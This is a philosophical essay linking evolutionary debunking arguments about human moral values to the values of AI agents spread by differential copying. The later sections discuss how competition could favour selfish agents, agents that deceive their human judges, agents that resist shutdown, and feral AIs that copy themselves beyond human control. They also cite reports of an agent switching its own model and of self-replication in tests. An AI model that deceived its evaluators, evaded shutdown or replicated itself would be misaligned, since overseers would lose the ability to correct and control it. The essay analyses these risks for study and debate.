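# Darwinian debunking arguments and the values of competing AI agents

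## How do Darwinian debunking arguments against human values work?

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes did not depend on whether it is true. Darwinian debunking arguments, which most philosophers call evolutionary debunking arguments, apply this idea to morality. Natural selection helped shape what humans approve of and condemn by favoring attitudes that led to more descendants. If moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, there seems to be no reason why those attitudes should also be correct. Such worries are as old as the theory of evolution, but their current form comes mainly from Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) and Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006).

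Street and Joyce wrote about human beings, but a similar question arises for future AI agents under differential copying, in which agents with some values are copied more often than agents with others, so that those values become more common. Neither philosopher discusses that case, and extending their arguments to it needs its own defence. Three imaginary lineages will serve as examples. A lineage is an AI agent together with the copies and modified successors descended from it. Reciprocity agents hold that one should return help, Welfare agents that one should promote the well-being of every sentient being, and Replication agents that more copies of themselves are intrinsically good. Whether a debunking argument threatens any of these values depends on how such arguments work in the human case, which philosophers have debated for two decades.

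### Undercutting a belief

Joyce's best-known illustration, which Neil Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, is a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A woman who has always believed this discovers that someone once slipped her the pill. Joyce thinks the discovery should shake her confidence and put the belief "on the dubious list". Napoleon did lose, and the pill is no evidence that he won. But it would have given her the same belief whoever had won, so she no longer has any reason to think that the belief is right.

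Epistemologists call this kind of discovery an undercutting (or undermining) defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. A lost dispatch that recorded a French victory would instead be evidence against the belief itself. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a person who settles what to believe by flipping a coin. Theories of justification differ over whether she is at fault while she does not know how she came by the belief, but Kahane holds that on any plausible theory she cannot justifiably keep it once she finds out.

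He sets out the general form of the argument in two premises:

- Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a certain proposition.
- Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth about the proposition.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise requires an off-track process that explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything sensitive to the truth. An unflattering cause isn't enough. Kahane mentions the speculation that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, Marx gave reasons for the theory, and a critic has to answer them. An irrelevant cause somewhere in a belief's history isn't enough either. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musically talented, but this is no reason to doubt relativity.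 Moral beliefs are more exposed to debunking than theories in physics or economics because people run out of reasons sooner in ethics. When asked why pain is bad, most people can say only that it plainly is. If there is a debunking explanation of why it seems so to them, they have no other support for the belief.

The schema concludes that a belief is unjustified, which leaves open whether it is true. Debunking the belief that abortion is wrong does not support the belief that it is permissible, which may itself be open to debunking. Joyce once wanted to go further, and *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on his earlier book *The Myth of Morality*, sets out what that would require. Suppose John is neurotically paranoid about Sally and would judge that she is out to get him whatever she did. We then have no reason to think his judgement is true, but to conclude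 that it is probably false, we would need separate knowledge that Sally is unlikely to be plotting against him. Likewise, to conclude that moral beliefs are probably false, we would need separate knowledge that there are probably no moral demands on anyone. According to the handout, Joyce's case for this is a version of an older argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that moral facts do not help explain what we observe, and if Harman's argument succeeds, it needs no support from evolution. Darwinian considerations therefore support the conclusion that moral beliefs are unjustified much better than the conclusion that they are probably false.

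Debunking arguments also differ in scope. A local argument challenges only some values. One example, from the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer, concerns trolley cases. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push one person onto the track for the same result. Greene suggests that natural selection gave humans a strong aversion to close-range violence, which is ancient, but no such aversion to killing by indirect means, which are recent. Singer infers that the difference between the two cases has no moral weight, and counts this in favour of utilitarianism.

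Kahane doubts that anyone can stop the argument there. If selection explains why people care more about those nearby than about strangers far away, it also explains why they care about others at all. Singer answers that reason, not an evolved instinct, extends concern to everyone equally. Kahane compares this to telling a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard that he should count every blade in the world, because his backyard is nothing special. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Appealing to self-interest doesn't help either, since it has the most obvious evolutionary explanation of all. So the local argument tends to become a global one, against all moral beliefs (Joyce's target) or against all beliefs about what is good or worth doing (the wider class that Street discusses).

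### Moral realism and antirealism

The epistemic premise makes sense only if there is some truth for the off-track process to miss. Kahane thinks debunkers often overlook that their argument therefore needs moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or would think on reflection.

Street illustrates this independence with the fact that Hitler was morally depraved. In one sense this fact depends on Hitler's own attitudes, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what he or anybody else thought about it, or would have thought after any amount of reflection. Non-naturalist realists think such truths are irreducible and cause nothing. Naturalist realists identify them with ordinary natural facts, much as chemists identify water with H2O.

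Antirealism here means the view that moral truths, if there are any, depend on the attitudes of those who value things. A person can still be wrong about what is right. Street's example is a constructivist, who says that a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her principles and her particular judgements until they fitted together. A man who believes that outsiders deserve worse treatment can then be mistaken, because he might give up that belief in reaching reflective equilibrium. The antirealist denies only that there is a further truth, independent of the entire set of attitudes, that the set as a whole could fail to match.

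For an antirealist of this sort, the origin of her deepest values is not much of a threat. Kahane draws from this the odd consequence that a philosopher who converted from antirealism to realism might have to give up some of her views about self-interest or killing, even if she had discovered no new moral consideration. Sinclair argues that the debunker doesn't need to assume realism, only that moral judgements are the kind of thing that can be justified, which some sophisticated antirealists accept. He may be right about the general form of the argument, but Street's version does need realism, because she designed it to challenge realists in particular.

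### Joyce: a moral sense for cooperation

Joyce fills in the causal premise with a history in two stages, which *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* lays out. The first stage is help among relatives. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when

r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C the cost to the helper and r the degree of relatedness between them. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a sacrifice for a brother pays, in the currency of genes, when he gains more than twice what the helper loses. The second stage is help for non-relatives in the expectation of a return. Selection favours this too where cycles of give and take are stable, and they are stable only if the participants watch for exploiters, who take help and give none, and turn against them.

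None of this yet involves morality, since bees cooperate without a conscience. Joyce therefore asks what kind of psychology would best keep humans helping. People might calculate what is good for their genes, but evolution could not give them knowledge of genes. They might simply want to help, but a stronger desire can override that one, and distraction or exhaustion can weaken it. Joyce hypothesises that humans are innately disposed to believe that they are required to help, whether they feel like it or not. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Evolution of Morality* explains that moral talk was also useful, because people in growing communities needed to know who could be trusted to repay a favour and learned this from moralising gossip.

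The fact that moral judgements helped our ancestors reproduce does not show that we would make them whether or not they were true. Mathematical judgements presumably helped our ancestors too, and nobody infers that arithmetic is unfounded. The handout therefore gives Joyce a further premise, that moral judgements would have improved reproduction even if they had not been true. Joyce supports this in his 2006 book by pointing out that the scientific account neither implies nor assumes that any moral judgement is true. Sinclair contrasts moral beliefs with beliefs about medium-sized objects such as boulders. We have to mention boulders to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one was rolling towards them, but we can explain why it helped them to believe in obligations by mentioning only the cooperation that followed.

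*Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, in *The Humanist*, calls Joyce's strategy "capacity debunking" and contrasts it with arguments, like Street's, about the content of particular values. The strategy leaves a gap, because if selection gave people only the ability to think in moral terms, then their upbringing and culture explain why one of them condemns eating meat and another does not. Joyce answers by changing the pill in his thought experiment. The new pill gives a person the concept of Napoleon and makes him form beliefs about Napoleon, but random events in his surroundings determine which beliefs he forms. Those beliefs are no better justified than the ones the original pill produced.

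The answer works only if the other causes are like the random events. But upbringing and culture include arguments, some of which might be good, as *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* emphasises. If people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, an account of their moral beliefs that mentions only genes and social surroundings is incomplete, just as an account of a mathematician's beliefs would be if it left out proof. This does not refute Joyce, because anyone who relies on it must still explain how people recognise such reasons. But it shows that biology alone cannot establish the causal premise in its global form.

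Sinclair objects to the inference itself, arguing that a belief can be justified even if we can explain it without assuming its truth. For example, we are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise played no part in causing that belief. The debunker therefore has to say what else is wrong with moral beliefs, and later versions of the argument try to do so.

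Joyce holds that moral language makes claims about demands that bind everyone regardless of their attitudes, and that nobody is justified in believing such claims. He also thinks that people have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction. In a later book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, he still argues from the unreliability of moral intuitions, though François Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, is not persuaded by his reasons for thinking them unreliable.

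### Street: the no-relation horn

Street begins by arguing that an animal that treated danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would run off cliffs or kill its young, and its values would die out. People in very different cultures tend instead to judge that their own survival counts in favour of an action, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves good treatment in return. This last judgement is the value of the Reciprocity lineage, and Street traces it to the advantages of reciprocal help. People could conceivably regard a kindness as a reason to harm the giver, but no known culture has held such a judgement among its deepest values. Chimpanzees also seem to experience being groomed or given food as calling for help in return.

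Selection is very unlikely to have acted on these judgements directly. It requires heritable differences, and whether a person accepts the statement "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends far more on culture and upbringing than on genes. Our ancestors were also protecting their young long before they could put reasons into words. Street therefore argues that selection acted directly on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective, wordless, motivating tendencies to experience one thing as calling for another. A bird that feels a pull towards feeding its chicks has a primitive form of such a tendency.

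Selection shaped these tendencies, and the tendencies influenced the full judgements that people make once they have language. Street accepts that people do not automatically endorse whatever they feel drawn to, and that they can notice a tendency in themselves and fight it. But she argues that if the basic tendencies had been very different, considered human judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. She imagines humans who had evolved more like lions, with males who often felt called on to kill offspring that were not their own and females who did not hold it against them. Humans might also have evolved to resemble social insects, devoted to the community and nearly indifferent to their own survival. Different intuitions would have led their moral philosophers to different theories.

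The realist now has to say how this influence relates to moral truth. He can deny any link (the no-relation horn of the dilemma) or assert one (the relation horn).

If the realist denies that evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value, he is like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He could arrive only by luck, and it would have to be remarkable luck, given how many different sets of values are logically possible. Street concludes that in that case most human value judgements are probably mistaken. This goes beyond undercutting our grounds for those judgements, since she infers that they are probably false from the number of ways of being wrong. A reader who distrusts that estimate can still draw the weaker conclusion that nobody has grounds for thinking our value judgements are close to the truth, which leaves the realist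 in nearly as much difficulty.

One objection is that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed them a good deal, so reflection may have corrected for the influence of selection, as a sailor uses a compass to correct for the wind. Street accepts that any full explanation of human values must mention reflection, but she denies that reflection lets anyone judge their values independently of those values. To criticise one value judgement, a person has to rely on others. Someone who argues against revenge might appeal to mercy or to the suffering that feuds cause, but the importance of mercy and suffering comes from the same inheritance as the taste for revenge. If selection contaminated all the values people started with, it also contaminated the values they use to assess them. Scientists also test some beliefs against others, but Street says there is no reason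 to think that most of their starting beliefs were wrong.

This is perhaps the most important step in her argument, and it depends on the word "whole". Kahane observes that human values vary greatly across cultures and periods, more than differences in factual belief can explain, and thinks it extremely implausible that every one of them has a straightforward evolutionary explanation. If some values escaped evolution's influence, and people could tell roughly which, they could use those values to check the rest. The sensible response would then be to lower one's confidence in each value in proportion to how much evolution shaped it.

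### Street: the relation horn

Street thinks the realist does better to assert a link between natural selection and moral truth. Many of the judgements that selection favoured do seem true, and that much overlap needs explaining. The obvious explanation is the tracking account, which says that selection favoured agents because they grasped moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested something like it to her in correspondence. He proposed that selection may have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks.

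A realist who says this is proposing a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with others. Street's alternative is the adaptive link account, which holds that selection favoured moral judgements because of the behaviour they caused, whether or not the judgements were true. She compares a moral judgement to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, or to the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect. All three link a circumstance to a response. The judgement that one should return help links receiving help to giving it, and creatures with that link benefited from the exchange. Moral judgements differ from reflexes in being conscious and open to revision, but they serve the same function from the standpoint of evolutionary biology.

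Both accounts explain why certain judgements became common, and Street compares them as hypotheses. The adaptive link account is more parsimonious because it requires only creatures, judgements, behaviour and offspring, whereas the tracking account also requires independent moral truths.

Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more offspring. This explanation of the belief is also clearer than the claim that we evolved to detect moral truths. Detecting a truth is an advantage only for some truths. Animals that notice fires and predators avoid being burned or eaten, but most would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and an organ for doing so would waste energy. Irreducible moral truths can't injure an animal that fails to notice them. Naturalists seem better placed, since they think moral facts are natural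 facts and can have effects, but they still have to say which natural fact makes it true that parents should care for their children, and why noticing it helped anybody.

Her last comparison concerns how much each account explains. People everywhere show some tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account explains this tendency by the fact that it directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that people have the tendency because outsiders really do deserve less. The accounts also differ over judgements that nobody makes, such as that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. On the adaptive link account, nobody makes them because they would have been useless or harmful to those who did, while a defender of the tracking account can say only that they are false.

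*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), another lecture handout, criticises this horn, arguing that the adaptive link account is too simple as it stands. The account requires a strong tie between judging and being motivated, but many judgements, such as "this is permitted but not required", seem to have no particular motive attached. It also leaves open why creatures did not evolve the motives without the judgements. Street suggests in a note that judgements are more flexible than reflexes, but she does not develop the point. These objections concern the account's details, and the handout allows that the adaptive link may be part of a fuller explanation.

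A second criticism in the same handout is more damaging because it concerns the claim that realists on this horn have no other option. "Tracking" can mean that selection pushed judgements towards the truth, for whatever reason, or that it did so because grasping the truth was itself an advantage. Street's three comparisons count against the second claim, but a realist needs only the first. Third-factor replies rely on this distinction. They hold that something else, such as survival or pleasure, explains both why a belief was selected and why it tends to be true.

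### A case against realism

Street calls the sceptical result implausible and far-fetched, and counts it against realism, the view that leads to it. She recommends giving up realism and keeping the values. An antirealist can relate selection to moral truth without claiming that selection tracked that truth. On this view, selection and many other causes gave people their starting attitudes, and what is valuable depends on those attitudes, for instance on which ones survive scrutiny in light of the rest. Evolutionary theory would have predicted that people think breaking their bones is bad, and it is bad. The match is no coincidence, because the badness depends on an attitude that came from selection. Street adds that the dilemma is not specifically Darwinian, since other causes of people's values could raise it too.

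Strictly, as *Applications in Metaethics* notes, Street has argued only that either antirealism is true or people should be sceptics about value, which leaves readers to decide which is easier to accept. Street herself chooses antirealism, while Joyce accepts scepticism in the case of morality. Kahane thinks they disagree about what kind of claim realism is. Joyce treats it as a claim about what moral words mean, and an unwelcome consequence does not change what words mean. Street treats it as a claim about value that has to fit with people's other beliefs about value, so an absurd consequence is a reason to drop it.

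The handout also questions whether antirealism solves the problem for Street. If a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes, it is unsurprising that people judge their own reasons fairly well. But people also make countless judgements about the reasons of others, and on Street's view the truth of these depends on what those others value. Nothing in a person's evolutionary history guarantees that their judgements about others are correct, especially when those others are people, or other beings, with a different history.

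### Koon: four premises and a forbidden forest

Neither Street nor Joyce stated the argument formally, and critics have attacked the principles about justification it seems to rest on. Justis Koon (2021) tries to repair it in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*. Some philosophers suspect that facts about the remote evolutionary past can never bear on whether a present belief is justified. Koon starts with this suspicion and offers a case in which readers have no stake in the outcome.

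In the year 2988 explorers from Earth meet the Transarcturians, aliens very like the human beings of the early twenty-first century, with universities, hospitals and moral philosophy. Huge regions of their planet are empty forest, which no Transarcturian will enter because it is forbidden. The explorers ask why it is forbidden. The question bewilders the ambassador, and a physicist suggests asking a philosopher or a priest. The explorers find strange plants and vast deposits of lead in the regions, and eventually hypothesise that the lead was once radioactive thorium, whose radiation did not hurt adults but caused mutations in their eggs and sperm. On this hypothesis, selection over hundreds of thousands of years gave the Transarcturians an innate aversion to these places, which they experience as an obligation. Anyone who approaches one of the regions has something like an intuition that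 she ought to go no further. Transarcturian philosophers debate whether the aim is to minimise the total time that Transarcturians spend in the regions or whether each person has a duty to stay out, which other duties can outweigh.

Koon concludes that once the Transarcturians hear the hypothesis and the evidence for it, they are no longer justified in believing that the zones are forbidden, at least if they mean this as a realist would. Most readers will probably agree. But readers without a stake may still have an opinion. Few people start out thinking that a forest could be forbidden in itself, so the belief may seem to collapse partly because they found it incredible in the first place. Even so, the case makes it hard to maintain that evolutionary history is never relevant, and Koon challenges realists to say how human morality differs.

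The argument itself has four premises, which in slightly simplified form are these:

- Empirical Premise: there is good reason to think that selection favoured the human moral sense mainly for some job other than getting moral questions right.
- Etiological Principle: if moral realism is true and the moral sense has this kind of history, the balance of independent evidence suggests that it is unreliable, unless people can confirm its reliability with some other faculty whose origins do not raise the same doubts.
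- Autonomy Clause: people have no other faculty with which to confirm it.
- Epistemic Principle: if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, moral beliefs lose their justification.

It follows that if moral realism is true, human moral beliefs are unjustified. Like Street, Koon intends this as a reason to give up realism.

In support of the Etiological Principle, Koon imagines a physicist handing a man called Pete a black box that clicks at intervals and supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop believing that it detects anything, even though he has no idea what morphic resonance fields would be like. The reasoning is statistical. A thing selected or designed for one function is useless for most others; the heart, for example, pumps blood well but cannot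 do arithmetic. A moral sense that selection favoured for the sake of cooperation is therefore unlikely, other things being equal, to be good at detecting moral truths as well.

The Autonomy Clause fails for some abilities of doubtful origin, such as reading. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped this ability much, but anyone can test it by writing a note and asking a friend to read it aloud. There is no comparable test for moral beliefs. If an experiment could confirm that cruelty is wrong, another could in principle reveal a duty to be cruel, and hardly anyone would accept that result.

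As Koon uses it, the Epistemic Principle requires only that the evidence should not, on balance, count against a faculty. Vision meets this requirement because the best accounts of how eyes evolved imply that selection favoured accurate ones. A stronger principle, requiring proof from outside that each faculty is reliable, would rule out trusting even eyesight, since people can check their senses only by using their senses. By "independent" Koon means that the moral sense cannot be used as evidence of its own reliability. Koon considers this restriction the least secure part of the argument.

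Debunkers usually support the remaining premise, the Empirical Premise, with a story of how morality could possibly have evolved, and *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* remarks that their critics usually accept it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, however, raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the particular hypotheses of Street and Joyce. Kahane thinks that such doubts do little to help the realist, because if human values came from genetic drift, the chance fluctuation of genes in a population, their origin would be even more like a coin flip than if they came from selection. Koon concedes that it is unclear whether the argument would still work if selection never shaped moral beliefs and they came instead from a general ability to process information. Readers who are unsure about the evolutionary history can treat the argument's conclusion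 as conditional on it.

Some researchers, including Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, accept that selection shaped parts of human moral thinking but doubt that it produced a special faculty for morality. Koon replies that the argument does not need one. It is enough if selection disposed people to accept two claims because doing so helped them cooperate, whether or not the claims were true. The first is that the lives and interests of others matter, and the second is that people sometimes ought to do things they don't want to do and won't profit from. Every ethical theory except some crude forms of egoism assumes both claims, and if they are unjustified, so is whatever people have based on them.

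## How could copying spread a value through a population of AI agents?

Street, Joyce and Koon use natural selection to explain why humans hold certain values. A debunking argument about AI agents would need a comparable explanation of how a value became common among them. That explanation need not involve genes, because the biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection in terms general enough to cover software. The debate about selection among AI agents starts from his three conditions.

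### Variation, inheritance and copying rates

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI agents:

- Variation: the agents differ in some trait.
- Inheritance (Hendrycks calls it retention): later agents tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- Differences in copying rate: agents with one form of the trait leave more copies than agents with another.

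AI agents vary because companies train different models and customers give the same model different instructions. Hendrycks imagines that most firms tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Training can favour some values over others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to score better on a chosen objective, the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Unlike training, differential copying changes how many agents run on each model rather than the model itself. Copying can spread a value only once some agent has it, whether through training or otherwise.

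Inheritance is easy for software. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can copy them exactly. A developer can also give a new agent an older agent's memories from its work, including any conclusions it reached about how to treat others. Animals cannot genetically pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Hendrycks adds that exact copying isn't necessary, because a new agent that imitates an older one or learns from the same data will resemble it enough.

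Some AI agents are copied more than others when companies run more copies of the models that sell, when investors fund successors to only some models, or when an agent can copy itself. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, measure an AI population in units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a standard model. By that measure, a value becomes more common when the agents that hold it get a larger share of the available computing power.

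### The arithmetic of the three lineages

Suppose that 100 agents in a population of 10,000 belong to the Reciprocity lineage. In every round of copying, each lineage's share of the population changes by a rule that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes from population genetics:

new share = old share × lineage's copying rate ÷ average copying rate.

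The average is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we compare Reciprocity agents with all the others. This leaves a simpler rule about odds, meaning the number of agents that hold a value divided by the number that do not:

new odds = old odds × (copying rate of holders ÷ copying rate of the others).

The odds of Reciprocity start at 1 to 99. If its agents leave 105 copies for every 100 that the same number of other agents leave, each round multiplies the odds by 1.05. The change is hardly visible at first, since the lineage's share is still only about 10% after 50 rounds. It passes one half in round 95. To reach 99% of the population, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of rounds this takes is

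ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 188.4,

so the lineage gets there in round 189. With an advantage of only 1% it needs 924 rounds.

How long that is depends on the length of a round. Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and deployment as a round, and estimate that it lasts roughly three months to a year. Hendrycks expects that AIs could eventually go through several generations in minutes.

| Copying advantage | Rounds from 1% to 99% | At one round a year | At one round every three months | At one round an hour |
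|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 924 years | 231 years | 39 days |
| 5% | 189 | 189 years | 47 years | 8 days |
| 50% | 23 | 23 years | 6 years | 1 day |
| 100% | 14 | 14 years | 3.5 years | 14 hours |

The table would be the same for the Welfare lineage, which cares about all sentient beings, and for the Replication lineage, which values copies of itself. The formula uses only a starting share and a ratio of copying rates, so the truth of a value, such as whether we really ought to return help, affects the result only if it changes one of the rates.

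When all three lineages compete at once, the rule holds for each pair. Suppose each starts with a third of the population, and for every 100 copies a Welfare agent leaves, a Reciprocity agent leaves 103 and a Replication agent 105. After 100 rounds, Replication has 87% of the population, Reciprocity 13% and Welfare less than 1%. These rates are invented, and if Welfare and Replication swapped rates, their final shares would swap too. Simulations of competing agents give some idea of which order is realistic.

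A value can also spread without causing any of the copying. Harris derives the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = covariance of the trait with relative copying rate + average change during inheritance.

Covariance measures only whether two things go together. Suppose the model that writes the best code happens to hold the Welfare value. Firms that want good code will then make more Welfare agents, even if nobody at those firms knows what the agents think about sentient beings. In Street's account of the human case, by contrast, value judgements spread by changing how people behaved.

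The simple odds rule applies only if copies keep the value. If a lineage has a 5% copying advantage but 5% of its copies lose the value in each round, the value slowly declines, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. Such losses could matter a great deal for AIs that design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its designer. Harris shows that when AIs design their successors, even the average copying rate need not rise over time. It does converge on the highest reachable level if copying rates have an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

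The rule also assumes a steady advantage. Agents that share weights and data centres can all fail together, and Lo and Zhao show that the type with the highest average *logarithm* of growth then wins in the long run. For example, a lineage might outgrow its rivals by 10% in nine rounds out of ten, then shrink relative to them in the tenth, to 30% of its previous relative size. Its odds would fall by 29% every ten rounds, even though its average growth ratio is 1.02.

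Finally, the advantage may depend on how common the value already is. Reciprocity agents gain from returning help only if they meet others who give it, and if they make up only 1% of the population, they may rarely meet any.

A value that makes its holders less likely to be copied declines by the same arithmetic. Lo and Zhao consider AIs that spend 5% of their resources on serving humans and get nothing extra in return. After 50 rounds, the ratio of these AIs to purely self-serving ones has fallen to about 8% of what it was at the start.

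### Hendrycks: competition favours selfish agents

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means that the behaviour spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a liver fluke has no intentions, but it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

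The argument is mostly about competition. An agent allowed to break the law when it won't get caught has every option a law-abiding agent has, and more. Firms and armies that use such agents will tend to beat those that don't, and rivals will copy the winners. An agent embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to remain in use. Agents can also spread by being useful or merely appearing useful, and people who reward AIs for answers they believe to be right may end up with AIs that tell them what they want to hear.

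Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms that made humans cooperative could do the same for AIs. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, and AIs far more capable than people might have as little to gain from cooperating with us, though they could still gain from helping one another.

Hendrycks does not compare particular values, but the argument has fairly clear implications for the three lineages. Reciprocity could do well, though its agents would mostly return help to other AIs. Welfare seems worst placed because its agents spend resources on beings who cannot repay them. Replication seems likely to do best, but agents with different values can behave in the same way. A Welfare agent might also resist being switched off because it can do more good while running, and might copy itself for the same reason. Selection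 for selfish behaviour would then favour it as much as a Replication agent that behaved the same way.

### Boudry and Friederich: selection as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They point out that dogs meet them too, yet most dogs are not selfish. Dogs are mostly gentle because breeders have long killed those that attack people or stopped them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to favour creatures that look after themselves, while breeders select for whatever traits they want. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

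Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also think that market competition doesn't have to reward selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines that crash. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and even its designers cannot fully see how it works. They reply that breeders shaped crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

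Boudry and Friederich make their most important concession about AIs that "go feral", meaning systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that this could produce dominance-seeking agents and gravely endanger human societies. Even then, the selection might not be blind, because intelligent agents could plan their own evolution.

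The domestication reply weakens Hendrycks's prediction, but the odds rule still applies because the reply changes only what determines the copying rates. If customers prefer considerate agents, Welfare may have the 5% advantage and Replication may die out. People choosing agents can also apply their moral opinions, which blind selection cannot do, but those opinions have the evolutionary history that Street and Joyce describe.

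One objection is that an agent could deceive its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This is a good answer to the worry about scheming agents, but deception can also spread among agents that have no hidden aims. In Harris's model, people allocate computing power to the AIs they judge best. If fooling the judges increases an AI's allocation, selection favours both real ability and the tendency to fool them. This only requires that some agents be slightly more misleading than others, for whatever reason, and pass the trait on. Harris suggests judging AIs by their performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human impressions.

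Punishing bad agents more severely does not reliably solve the problem either. Lo and Zhao describe a case where people restrict the copying of agents they judge to be self-serving, and about one in ten of these judgments is wrong. Before any penalty, an agent that really serves humans leaves 10% fewer copies than an openly self-serving one, and an agent that convincingly pretends to serve them leaves 15% fewer. If the penalty is a 10% cut in copying, openly self-serving agents still leave the most copies. At 30%, the agents that really serve humans do. At 90%, the pretenders do, because they avoid the penalty altogether while agents that really serve humans sometimes receive it by mistake.

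### The debate in 2026

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws much the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in open environments without such control. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. They argue that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry, who quotes and answers their main objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That example is weaker than it looks, since a chess program can only play chess.

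The three authors also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred crops and dogs to their own tastes, and expects variety instead of convergence on one selfish type. He may be right about traits that people want for different reasons. But a trait that kept an agent running whoever owned it, such as being hard to do without, could spread among all the versions.

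Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test a complex system only by observing its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, since AIs can do well by appearing useful. The two sides therefore expect some of the same behaviour and disagree mainly about what would happen if human control weakened.

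In 2026 people still make most choices about which agents to keep and copy. Lo and Zhao, writing in November, say that humans retain considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated. Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) says that designers, programmers, consumers and regulators do the selecting. AIs increasingly help design their successors, but according to Harris people still control the computers that run them. Boudry notes that human designers set the tests that largely decide which agents have offspring even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose coding agents rewrite themselves. There are early exceptions. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that an agent changed the model it ran on without being told to. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without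 Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), some models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

Neither case is a population of agents living and competing on its own, and it may be hard to tell when one has formed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the line between breeder and ecosystem is useful but will be hard to enforce until someone defines it in measurable terms. Boudry finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He doubts this would be the end of the world, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But he agrees with Müller and his co-authors that such agents would be hard to eliminate, because every attempt to destroy them would spare the ones best at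 escaping.

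## Do cooperative and welfare-promoting values survive competition?

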